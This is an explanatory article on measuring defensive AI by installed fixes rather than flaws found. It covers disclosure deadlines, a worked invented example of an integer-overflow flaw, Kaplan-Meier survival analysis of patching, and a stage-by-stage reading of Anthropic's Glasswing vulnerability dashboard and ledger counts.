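# Measuring defensive AI by fixes installed rather than flaws found

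## Findings, fixes and installed fixes

Defensive AI is the use of artificial intelligence to protect computer systems from attack. Much of it consists of searching software for security flaws so that its maintainers can fix them before an attacker uses them. AI models now search very quickly, but fixes still depend on a long line of people, many of them unpaid volunteers, ending with whoever looks after each machine that runs the software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, and to its knowledge the projects had fixed 629. Neither number measures how many machines run a fixed version.

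### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and records

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, essentially defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning they can read data they should not see, alter data they should not touch, or stop the product working. A bug with no effect on security, such as an invoicing program printing the date in the wrong font, does not belong in the catalogue, whereas a flaw that let a stranger open other customers' invoices would be a vulnerability.

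An exploit is a working method of using a weakness to cause harm, often a short program or a specially built file. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was then keeping from general release, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. The model then built an exploit that forges certificates, the credentials by which a browser recognises a bank's website. With a forged certificate, an attacker's copy of the bank's site would look genuine. The flaw now has a patch, a change to the code that removes it.

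Patching is the usual remedy. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, notes that more vendors are trying others, such as temporarily switching off the vulnerable code.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID is a unique public label for a flaw, such as CVE-2026-5194 for the one in wolfSSL. It lets a software vendor, a hospital and a newspaper be sure they are referring to the same flaw. The CVE Record is the public description filed under that label. People say "a CVE" for either, and the CVE Program's *Terminology* marks the bare word as ambiguous. The Program authorises CVE Numbering Authorities to issue the labels. These include vendors, open-source foundations and national response teams.

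A GitHub Security Advisory is a notice that a project publishes on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* describes the intended process, in which the maintainer (the person or team responsible for the software) opens a private draft, prepares the fix in a temporary private copy of the code, and publishes the advisory once the patch is out. GitHub reviews the advisory and may then send automatic alerts, through its Dependabot service, to projects that use the affected package.

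Neither a CVE ID nor an advisory proves that a fix exists. A flaw can have a CVE ID before it has a patch. If a maintainer publishes an advisory without a fixed version, Dependabot warns users but offers them no safe version to upgrade to. Some maintainers also ship a fix without ever publishing an advisory.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

People who find a flaw in someone else's software customarily follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which they tell the vendor privately and the public hears about the flaw only after the vendor has prepared a fix. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre for such reports, describes five roles. A finder identifies the flaw, a reporter notifies the vendor, the vendor makes the fix, and a deployer applies it to running systems. A coordinator may step in when there are many vendors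 or when one of them stops answering. One organisation often fills several roles. A cloud company that writes its own software is both vendor and deployer, so it can patch its own systems very quickly.

Finders keep a new flaw secret because disclosing it before a fix exists would give attackers an advantage until the fix arrives. They also set deadlines for disclosure, because otherwise a vendor could leave the report unaddressed for years.

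The usual deadline has been 90 days. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to make a patch available. If it did, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it, so a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero normally published the details anyway. For a flaw that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days instead of 90. These deadlines are conventions, and the CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy of its members.

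The 90-day convention is changing quickly, and AI is the stated reason. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that 90 days rested on two assumptions: that fixes are made at human speed, and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Models can now help write fixes, and when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero moved to disclosing flaws 90 days after they are reported, whether or not they are fixed. It will cut that to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

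The two disagree about the waiting period after a patch. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will generally hold back full technical details for 30 days once a patch exists, so that users can install it. Silvanovich considers such a period meaningless, because attackers can work out the bug from the patch almost at once. In practice, the flat rule mostly gives vendors that patch sooner more time before publication and those that patch later less. A vendor that patches on day 47 now has 43 days instead of 30, and one that patches on day 83 has seven.

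Vendors told Project Zero about the drawbacks of shorter windows. A sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. Vendors might also fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious ones, or decide that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore shortened the windows gradually.

Some projects are choosing to handle some of their vulnerability reports in public. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, welcomes a decision by curl, a data-transfer tool, to send low- and medium-severity reports straight to its public bug tracker.

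### The chain, and an invented flaw

There are eight steps from the first suspicion of a flaw to a protected machine. "Downstream" means everyone who depends on the code, including Linux distributions, other software packages and end users.

| Stage | Who acts | What marks its completion |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate finding | A person or an AI tool | The finder flags a possible vulnerability |
| Validation | Someone other than the finder | That person reproduces the flaw and judges it real |
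| Report | The reporter | The maintainer has the details |
| Acknowledgement | The maintainer | The maintainer replies |
| Upstream fix | The maintainer | The project's own code contains the correction |
| Release | The maintainer | Users can download a corrected version |
| Downstream adoption | Distributions, app makers, device makers | Their products include the corrected version |
| Installed fix | The deployer | The corrected version runs on the machine |

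The upstream fix and the release are separate stages because weeks can pass between correcting the project's code and offering users a corrected version.

libmoth is an invented library that opens image files. A library is ready-made code that other programs build in, and libmoth is used in photo apps, web servers, a Linux distribution and hospital scanners. Every image file begins with its width and height, which libmoth multiplies to work out how much memory to set aside, at one byte per pixel. It stores the answer in a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, so anything larger wraps round and starts again from zero. If an attacker builds a file with a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537, the true product is 4,295,032,832, but libmoth stores 65,536. It sets aside room for only one row of the image, then copies the second row over whatever is next in memory. A skilled attacker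 may be able to choose what is written there and take over the program.

An AI model flags the multiplication. So far this is only a candidate, and it may be wrong, since an earlier check in libmoth might reject any image more than 20,000 pixels wide and so prevent the faulty calculation. It may also duplicate another finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company lowered three of its published totals in November 2026, largely because many of the findings it had reported duplicated others it had reported.

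Next, a skilled person has to build the malicious file, crash libmoth with it and judge how serious the crash is. This takes time, and the libmoth candidate may wait behind thousands of others. Valsorda (2026), a former lead of the Go programming language's security team, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to working out which ones are real.

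Suppose the flaw is real. libmoth may have no security contact. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* describes reporters searching a project's change history for email addresses, and warns of lost reports. If the report does arrive, it reaches one person with a day job, who may not open it for a month or may decide that the flaw is not one libmoth promises to protect against. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are badly short of capacity, and some have asked it to send reports more slowly. Under its new policy, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply.

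The maintainer then adds a size check to the main image function but overlooks the thumbnail function, which does the same multiplication. Someone marks libmoth as fixed, although the thumbnail function still has the flaw. Even experts can disagree about whether a bug is fixed. Project Zero often goes back and forth with a vendor several times before they agree.

A correction may also be complete but sit in the development copy for ten weeks, waiting for the next version. During that time, libmoth would count as "patched upstream" under the glossary of Anthropic's dashboard, which requires only that a patch has landed, but not under the dashboard's main page, which describes the term as covering fixes that maintainers have created and released. When the new version comes out, the release notes might mention only "better handling of large images". GitHub also warns about vague notes like these,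 because they give downstream users no sign that the update matters for security.

The Linux distribution picks up the new version within a week. The photo app keeps the old code because its developers copied libmoth into their own program years ago and nobody there remembers. The scanner manufacturer has to retest its whole device before it can adopt the new version. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", the period when the owner of the code has a fix but the makers of finished products have not yet included it.

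The last step is installing the fix on each affected machine, which can be delayed or left unfinished. A phone owner may dismiss the update. An administrator may install it on a web server but never restart the server, so the old code keeps running in memory. A hospital may be unable to take its scanner offline for months. As Willis puts it, a flaw is fixed for end users only once they have downloaded and installed the update.

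### Protection starts at the end of the chain

Until somebody downstream acts, every machine that runs libmoth is as vulnerable as it was before the model flagged the multiplication. The finding can even add a little risk, because a secret is more likely to leak the more people know it and the longer they have to keep it. Meanwhile, an attacker with a similar model can run the same search. A finding can help before a patch exists, for instance if an administrator hears of the flaw and blocks image uploads for a week, but the protection still comes from the administrator's action.

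Releasing the fix protects those who install it but, for a time, makes things worse for those who do not. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of libmoth, see the added check on width and height, and work out what kind of file it blocks, which can help them attack people who have not updated. Security people call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a fix exists, and an n-day if they use it after the fix is public. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to exploitation as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model of how attackers behave.

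In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes opening a public fix for a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. Within minutes, his server's logs showed requests probing for that exact flaw. This evidence comes from one server and doesn't show that anyone broke in. He also found that his own AI agents could locate the exploit from a rough idea of the bug, so attackers may not need the text of a patch to find a flaw.

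Suppose libmoth runs on a million machines and 60 per cent of them have the fix a month after release. The other 400,000 remain open to an attack that the release has made easier to build. Withholding the fix would leave all million open to anyone who found the flaw independently. How much good the release does depends on how quickly attackers act and on remediation uptake, which is the share of affected installations that have the fix in place at a stated time after its release.

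### Which stage to count

Anyone measuring how much an AI system has helped defenders has to choose which stage of this chain to count.

One way to measure defensive AI is to count the flaws it finds, preferably validated ones, because they show what the model can do. Later steps depend on other people's time, and publication comes late. Anthropic has called publicly disclosed vulnerabilities a lagging indicator of its models' abilities. The other way is to count fixes, because they show what defenders gained. On its dashboard, Anthropic calls the number of patches a slow proxy for impact, but a more reliable one than the number of confirmed findings. It also cautions that an upstream patch may not be widely installed.

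## Measuring how long flaws stay open

A machine that gets a fix on the day of release and one that gets it a year later both count as one installed fix, but the second was vulnerable for a year longer. A measure of defensive value therefore needs durations as well as counts. Durations are hard to average because at any moment some machines still lack the fix, and nobody knows when they will get it. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and security researchers have borrowed their solution, survival analysis. Farris, Sullivan and Cybenko (2017) applied it to flaws on company networks in *Vulnerability survival analysis*. They wrote that security engineers at the time counted severe flaws and paid almost no attention to how long each one lasted.

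### The survival curve and the hazard rate

In a survival analysis of patching, fixing a machine counts as its "death". The survival curve, S(t), is the share of affected machines still vulnerable t days after the clock starts. It begins at or near 1 and never rises. If the clock starts when the fix is released, remediation uptake on day t is 1 − S(t). The half-life is the first day on which S(t) is 0.5 or less.

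The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance that a machine still vulnerable on day t gets its fix that day. Suppose 200 of 1,000 machines are still vulnerable on day 30 and administrators fix ten of them that day. The hazard is 10/200, or 5 per cent, although those ten are only 1 per cent of the original 1,000. In continuous time, h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), the speed at which the curve S(t) is falling divided by its height. A hazard near zero means that almost nobody is fixing the remaining machines, whether there are many or few.

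### Ten machines

Suppose ten machines run the vulnerable version of libmoth, the invented image library, and days are counted from the release of the corrected version. Administrators update six of them, on days 2, 5, 5, 9, 14 and 30. One machine becomes unobservable on day 20, perhaps because someone switched it off or moved it behind a firewall. Observation ends on day 45 with three machines still vulnerable.

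Nobody knows the true duration for four of the ten. The lost machine was vulnerable for at least 20 days, and the other three for at least 45. Statisticians call this censoring, and the Kaplan-Meier estimator is the standard way of handling it. For each day on which somebody installs a fix, take n, the number of machines in view and still vulnerable just before, and d, the number fixed that day. The share surviving that day is 1 − d/n, and S(t) is the product of those shares up to day t:

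S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every fix date up to t

| Day | In view and vulnerable (n) | Fixed (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 0.778 | 0.700 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.600 |
| 14 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.375 |

The half-life is 14 days, and an estimated 37.5 per cent of machines are still vulnerable on day 45. The lost machine counts as vulnerable until day 20 and then leaves n, which does not itself move the curve but makes n 4 rather than 5 on day 30. The final figure would be 30 per cent if the analyst had assumed that the machine was fixed on day 20, and 40 per cent if the analyst had assumed that it stayed vulnerable throughout.

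The area under the curve is the average time a machine spent vulnerable. Over 45 days it comes to (2 × 1) + (3 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.7) + (5 × 0.6) + (16 × 0.5) + (15 × 0.375), or 24.1 days. Multiplying by ten machines gives about 241 exposure-days, the number of vulnerable machines summed over the days they stay vulnerable. Adding up only the observed exposure-days gives 220. The other 21 are the estimated exposure of the lost machine after day 20.

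That allowance assumes that the lost machine would have gone on to behave like the machines still being tracked. The assumption is wrong if people tend to switch off their oldest and worst-kept machines. The method also allows only one fix per machine. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), which tested whether notifications led websites to correct a misconfiguration, had to treat every corrected site as corrected for good. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), a study of the main public store of Java packages, likewise misses flaws that come back in a later release. Restoring a laptop from an old backup would cause the same error.

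Ten thousand machines may also represent far fewer than ten thousand independent cases. A company that pushes an update to 50,000 laptops overnight, for example, has made one decision. In the notification study, sites with the same owner tended to behave alike, so the researchers reweighted the curve to keep one large owner from dominating it.

### What the mean time to remediate leaves out

Most organisations report a single number, the mean time to remediate (MTTR), and usually calculate it from closed cases alone. For the ten machines, this gives 65/6, or 10.8 days, which is less than half the average exposure. The calculation leaves out the four machines whose fix nobody observed.

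This moves the mean in the wrong direction. If the administrator had never updated the machine fixed on day 30, the mean would have fallen to 7.0 days, even though one more machine would still be vulnerable. If the team updated the three stragglers on day 100, the mean would rise to 40.6 days. *Remediation Half‑Life*, by Empirical Security, which sells this kind of analysis, describes the same effect in practice, where a team can improve its MTTR by closing the easy cases and leaving the hard ones.

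Jay Jacobs of Cyentia, a firm that analyses security data, showed how much the choice of method matters in a 2023 post, *Why your MTTR is Probably Bogus*. His sample had 750 closed vulnerabilities and 250 open ones. The closed cases alone had a mean of 70 days and a median of 20. Counting the open ones as closed on the day they were last seen raised the mean to 108 days and the median to 24. On the Kaplan-Meier curve, 36 per cent were still open after three months. He could not calculate a mean from the curve, which never reached zero because the longest-running case was still open. He adds that the simpler averages depend on how long someone has been collecting data, because six months of records cannot contain a case that took a year to close.

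The error also occurs in published work. *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability*, from the scanner maker Tenable, left out flaws that organisations never fixed, on the grounds that they could skew the results. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) is more careful. It covers 44,450 pairs of a flaw and a Java project exposed to it, but it observed a dated adoption of the fix in only 1,677. Where projects adopted the fix after disclosure, the median delay was 88.1 days. The study uses the dated pairs only for questions that need an adoption date. A reader who took 88 days as the typical delay for all exposed projects would be badly misled.

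*The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by Qualys, another scanner maker, analyses about a billion records of flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Between the year to October 2024 and the year to October 2025, the mean time from detection to closure fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, but the share of cases still open 28 days after a flaw entered the catalogue rose from 27 to 35 per cent.

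Part of that contrast comes from counting the two figures from different start dates. When both are counted from entry into the catalogue, the mean fell only from 37.6 days to 36.5. It still fell in a year when more flaws were open at every milestone Qualys reports, because the share of cases closed by the end of observation dropped from 96.4 to 91.1 per cent and the average therefore left out more of the slow ones.

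Another common measure is the share of flaws closed by the end of the year. It counts a flaw found in January the same as one found in mid-December, though the January flaw had eleven months to be closed. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that to follow each flaw through its whole life, Verizon's annual report on data breaches uses survival curves instead of this kind of snapshot.

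Even a mean that covered every case would not show whether fixes arrive steadily or in batches. An organisation that installs updates continuously, taking 30 days on average, has the same mean as one that installs everything at once every 60 days, because a fix there also waits 30 days on average. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, modelled comparisons like this with invented inputs. The model estimated how much pressure from attackers the defences could absorb before attackers adapted faster than the fixes went in. A two-month calendar lowered that limit by 17.4 per cent compared with continuous installation at the same mean, and a monthly calendar lowered it by 5.2 per cent. These figures describe a model, not any real company, but the point that schedules with the same mean can give different protection is sound.

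Qualys keeps MTTR as a measure of how quickly teams work once a flaw has entered their process. It measures that well enough for closed cases, but it can't measure exposure.

### Curves with the same half-life

The half-life avoids the worst of these problems, because a case that stays open forever affects it no more than one that closes a day after the halfway point. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how long the slower half of cases take to close. Three standard shapes show how much that can matter.

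The exponential curve, S(t) = e^(−λt), has a constant hazard λ. Its half-life is 0.693/λ, and half of the remaining unpatched machines are fixed in each half-life. The Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/η)^β), adds a shape parameter β. If β is below 1, the hazard falls over time because the machines that are easiest to fix are fixed first. If β is above 1, the hazard rises, and if β is exactly 1, the curve is exponential. In a plateau curve, S(t) = p + (1 − p)e^(−λt), a share p of machines never gets the fix.

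The table gives the share still vulnerable under each shape, with parameters chosen so that every curve has a half-life of 14 days.

| Shape | Day 14 | Day 45 | Day 90 | Day 365 | Average exposure in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50% | 10.8% | 1.2% | below 0.01% | 20 days |
| Weibull, β = 0.5 | 50% | 28.9% | 17.2% | 2.9% | 51 days |
| Plateau, p = 20% | 50% | 23.4% | 20.1% | 20.0% | 84 days |

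The two cases have the same half-life, but one has four times as much exposure as the other. If more than half the machines never get the fix, the half-life is undefined.

Real patching data look much more like the lower rows. In Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, organisations closed half of their vulnerabilities within the first month, but 16 per cent stayed open for more than a year. An exponential curve with a one-month half-life would leave only about one in 4,000 open after a year. In Qualys's latest year, the open share fell from 68.1 to 35.0 per cent between days 7 and 28, an average hazard of about 3.2 per cent a day. Between days 280 and 364 it fell from 9.7 to 9.0 per cent, a hazard of under 0.1 per cent a day. Qualys cautions that flaws added late in the year were observed for less time, which can make the tail look slightly better than it is.

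Flaws that stay open unusually long also affect backlogs. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) found that the time vulnerabilities stay open has a heavy tail, meaning that very long cases are far more common than under an exponential distribution. The number of open flaws on a given day then depends on events long past, even if new flaws arrive at random. A burst of new findings could therefore keep a backlog high long after the burst ended.

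The area under the curve includes the long tail that a half-life misses. Qualys calls this area "Risk Mass" and calculates it for Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool that attackers used for 30 days before it became public. An average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated some 33,000 exposure-days. About 12,000 of these came before disclosure, 6,200 in the next 23 days, and 14,600 after that. A dashboard of closure times would mostly reflect the 6,200 from the 23 days after disclosure.

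### Where the clock starts

The Follina figures depend on Qualys's decision to start counting at the first attack, and every duration in this field depends on a similar choice. Suppose a libmoth developer introduces the faulty multiplication on 1 February 2020, and an AI model flags it on 2 March 2026. The maintainer gets the report on 16 March, releases a corrected version on 1 June and publishes an advisory on 1 July. A hospital installs the fix on 11 July.

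| Clock starts at | Days until the hospital has the fix | What the duration covers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2,352 | The whole time the hospital could have been attacked, if it used libmoth from the start |
| Discovery | 131 | Everything after somebody knew |
| Report | 117 | The maintainer's work and the hospital's |
| Release | 40 | The time when a fix was there to install |
| Disclosure | 10 | The hospital's response to a public warning |

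All five durations are correct, so someone who wanted to praise or blame the hospital could pick whichever suited them. The choice matters for AI because a system that finds a six-year-old flaw before it turns seven shortens only the duration that starts when the flaw was introduced. The other four start at discovery or later, so they don't reflect the gain.

*Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Lidestri and Rowe, 2022) measured the time to patch for one collection of operating-system flaws from two starting points. The median flaw got a vendor's patch 1,410 days after the release of the earliest affected version. Measured from disclosure, the median was minus one day. That figure is largely a result of coordinated disclosure and has little to do with how fast anyone works.

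When lifespans were counted from the first affected release, the best Weibull fit had β = 1.26, so a flaw's chance of getting a patch rose as it aged. For flaws patched after disclosure, counted from disclosure, β was 0.70, so the chance fell over time. Including unpatched flaws as censored cases raised the median lifespan from 1,410 to 1,485 days. The fitted curve understates the tail, with about 12 per cent of flaws still unpatched after ten years, against 18 per cent on the Kaplan-Meier curve.

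Two studies that share some researchers differ even more. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) measured from the CVE's publication, or from the first code change that mentioned its ID if that came sooner, and found a median of 34 days to a fix in the project's code. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) measured from the code change that introduced the flaw and found 1,976 days, about 5.4 years.

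Both medians may be too short. The 34-day study kept only fixes made within a year, which left 62,800 of 97,700 project-flaw pairs. If all the dropped pairs had taken longer than a year, the median for the full set would be close to 150 days. The kernel study left out cases without a dated fix, and its starting dates are approximate. Developers often merge many small changes into one before adding them to the kernel. Many flaws also trace back to a single change of April 2005, when Linus Torvalds moved the code to a new system without its earlier history, so older flaws appear to date from that day.

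The measured time to a fix can also depend on where the clock starts in a chain of software. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) studied Java packages that inherit a flaw through other packages. Ten links away from the original flaw, the mean time to a fix was 2,075 days counted from that flaw, and 59 days counted from the package's own first faulty version. A maintainer at the tenth link may have acted quickly even though users were exposed for more than five years.

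### Instruments and their errors

To measure how long a flaw stays open, someone has to check which machines have the fix, and no single method covers every machine. An internet scan sends a request to every public address and reads the version number that comes back, but it can't reach machines behind a firewall.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for a year for servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. The share of servers with a version open to one token-theft flaw fell from 55 to 24 per cent in the seven months after the fix. The researchers also followed individual addresses and found that, across five flaws, between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent of the vulnerable addresses had upgraded by the end of the year, while between 30 and 65 per cent had vanished. New servers had arrived with newer versions, which lowered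 the vulnerable share. They conclude that a falling vulnerable share is weak evidence of patching where machines come and go this quickly.

However, their upgrade rates are probably somewhat too low. Servers can change addresses, and the median address appeared on only five days, so a server that moved and then upgraded would be counted as vanished rather than upgraded. For three of the five flaws, the fix also came out before the scans began, so the servers that upgraded promptly had already left the vulnerable group.

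Whether to count a vanished machine as fixed depends on the question being asked. A scrapped server is no longer exposed, so its exposure-days end. But scrapping a server doesn't show that people install fixes, and a machine that has only changed address may be as vulnerable as before. The safer default is to treat a vanished machine as censored on the day it vanished, as with the machine lost on day 20.

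Scans that rely on version numbers can also count patched servers as unpatched. Linux distributions often backport a fix, copying it into an older version without changing the version number that the program announces. In *OpenSSH deployment trivia*, Bern replied to a count of 6,783,467 servers still using version 7.4 of OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. Bern's own servers announced versions 7.4 and 8.0, but both were still receiving security fixes. In *Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns*, West and Moore reduced this error by focusing on servers that also announce a patch level and by tracking which backports fix which flaws.

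Inside organisations, the main source is scanner telemetry, which records when a scan first detects a flaw on a machine and when the flaw is gone. The first detection may come weeks after the machine became vulnerable. Qualys's records come from more than 10,000 organisations, but all of them bought a scanner, and companies that buy scanners may well patch faster than those that don't. Qualys also excludes records marked as ignored, disabled or deleted. If customers use those labels for flaws they have given up on, the curve will look better than it should. Ticketing systems provide weaker evidence still because, as Omelchenko notes, a closed ticket doesn't show that the machines were updated.

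Endpoint data come from software on the device itself, such as an antivirus program that reports which versions are present. They are the closest thing to a direct view of the last step. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues describe a study by Nappa and colleagues that followed 8.4 million machines over five years, covering 1,593 flaws in ten common desktop programs. Selection is again a weakness, because the data cover only machines whose owners installed the reporting software. The data can also be wrong about a server that nobody has restarted since an update, if the program reads the version on disk rather than the one in memory.

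For open-source libraries, the number of package downloads is often the only public figure, but it doesn't measure how many machines have the fix installed. An automated build system that downloads the corrected libmoth on each of its 500 daily runs adds 500 downloads a day and may protect nobody. A company that downloads it once and copies it to 10,000 machines adds only one download.

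## From AI finding to maintainer's fix

The early steps, from a candidate finding to a fix in the project's own code, are the easiest to follow from outside, because several companies that search for flaws with AI publish running counts. The fullest record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, and used the same model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It has released only totals and selected examples from the partners, so outsiders can examine only the open-source scan stage by stage.

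### The dashboard, stage by stage

According to Anthropic, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. Six outside security firms review the candidates by reproducing each flaw and judging how serious it is. They had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 of those real.

Reports then reach maintainers by two routes. The firms write up flaws they have confirmed, and 1,862 reports had been sent this way. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In total, 680 projects had received 5,087 reports. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 and patched 629.

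The table sets these counts beside those that Anthropic published on 22 May.

| Stage | 22 May | Rate | 2 November | Rate | Rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | | 37,966 | | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 8.3% | 6,376 | 16.8% | Candidates |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 90.8% | 6,009 | 94.2% | Reviewed |
| Reported after review | 467 | 27.1% | 1,862 | 31.0% | Judged valid |
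| Reported without review | 1,129 | | 3,225 | | |
| All reports | 1,596 | | 5,087 | | |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 90.9% | 3,635 | 71.5% | All reports |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 6.1% | 629 | 12.4% | All reports |

Only 31 per cent of the 6,009 valid findings had gone out as reviewed reports. Dividing the total of 5,087 reports by the 6,009 gives a misleading 85 per cent, because most of those reports never went through the review that produced the 6,009. Some of the other 4,147 valid findings are flaws that someone had already reported, but Anthropic also has many confirmed bugs that it has not had the capacity to report. Much of the drop therefore happens before any maintainer is involved.

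The 629 patches are 12.4 per cent of the reports but only 1.7 per cent of the candidates. The smaller figure counts as unfixed about 31,600 candidates that no outside firm has examined, most of which no maintainer has seen, so it mixes Anthropic's review backlog with the maintainers' work. It is a fair measure of how much of the model's output has become fixes, but the 12.4 per cent is a better measure of what maintainers did with the reports they got. Neither figure is the share of real flaws fixed, because nobody knows how many of the unreviewed candidates and unchecked reports are real.

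Both percentages also leave out how long ago each flaw was reported. Anthropic's list includes findings dated 31 October that it had reported by 2 November, and each counts as unpatched just as an open report from April does. A survival curve starting from each report date would handle these censored cases properly, but Anthropic has not published one.

In the 164 days between May and November, the patched share doubled, but the number of reports without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic's totals grew by 3,491 reports and 532 patches, or between six and seven new reports for every new patch. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated the November counts at the end of that month, when they were still the latest.

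The backlog of unreviewed candidates is growing too. In June, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at the pace it had reported flaws until then. The firms have since sped up to about 27 reviews a day, but at that pace they would need more than three years to review the 31,600 remaining candidates, even if the models found nothing new.

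### Why so few patches

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure window. Anthropic was also probably missing some fixes, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without publishing an advisory. The company then has to have Claude scan for the change. Finally, the reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do.

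The point about timing has weakened since then. The 90 days for the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May ran out on 20 August at the latest. In early September, the dashboard showed 421 patches for all reports, as Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even if every one of those patches belonged to the May group, which is very unlikely, only 26 per cent of that group had been fixed. This bound is rough because Anthropic later found that some of its reports were duplicates, but most of the early reports clearly remained unpatched after their 90 days.

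There is an undercount, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large it is. Even perfectly efficient maintainers would not reach a fix rate of 100 per cent. Some of the 3,225 unchecked reports describe flaws that do not exist, and some real flaws fall outside what a project promises to protect against, so its maintainers will never patch them.

Anthropic also wrote in May that bugs rated high or critical took an average of two weeks to patch. Maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 such bugs reported. The average leaves out the other 455, as does any mean time to remediate calculated from closed cases, and the patched bugs were probably the easier or more urgent ones.

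That leaves overload, for which there is strong evidence from outside Anthropic. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, cites a count of 88,601 CVEs published by 29 October 2026, up 125 per cent on the same date in 2025. Open-source volunteers have to handle many of these. Evans (2026) writes in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale. Anthropic's 5,087 reports add to those from many other sources.

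### VulnCheck's recount

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a record it calls the ledger. Each entry begins as a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the details of a finding. Anthropic can publish the hash at once and the details later, and anyone can then check that the two match. The project and type of bug appear only when the disclosure window closes.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, counted the ledger's entries and got a much less flattering result. Of 7,349 entries, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the rest were 4,866 flaws that had been reported but not fixed and 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported. Poireault describes all entries that were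 neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated, which cannot be right, because most of them went to maintainers without an outside check.

So there are two counts of fixes for the same day, 629 and 217. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) points out that the dashboard and the ledger track different stages of the process. Anthropic has not explained the gap between the fix counts and had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when his article came out. Most likely, Anthropic marks a ledger entry as fixed only when it reveals the details, some weeks after the patch. Until then, a patched flaw would still be listed as "disclosed", which in the ledger means reported to the maintainer.

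That would fit the history, since the dashboard has shown more patches than the ledger at every check: 97 against 27 in late spring, 421 against 202 in early September, and 629 against 217 in November.

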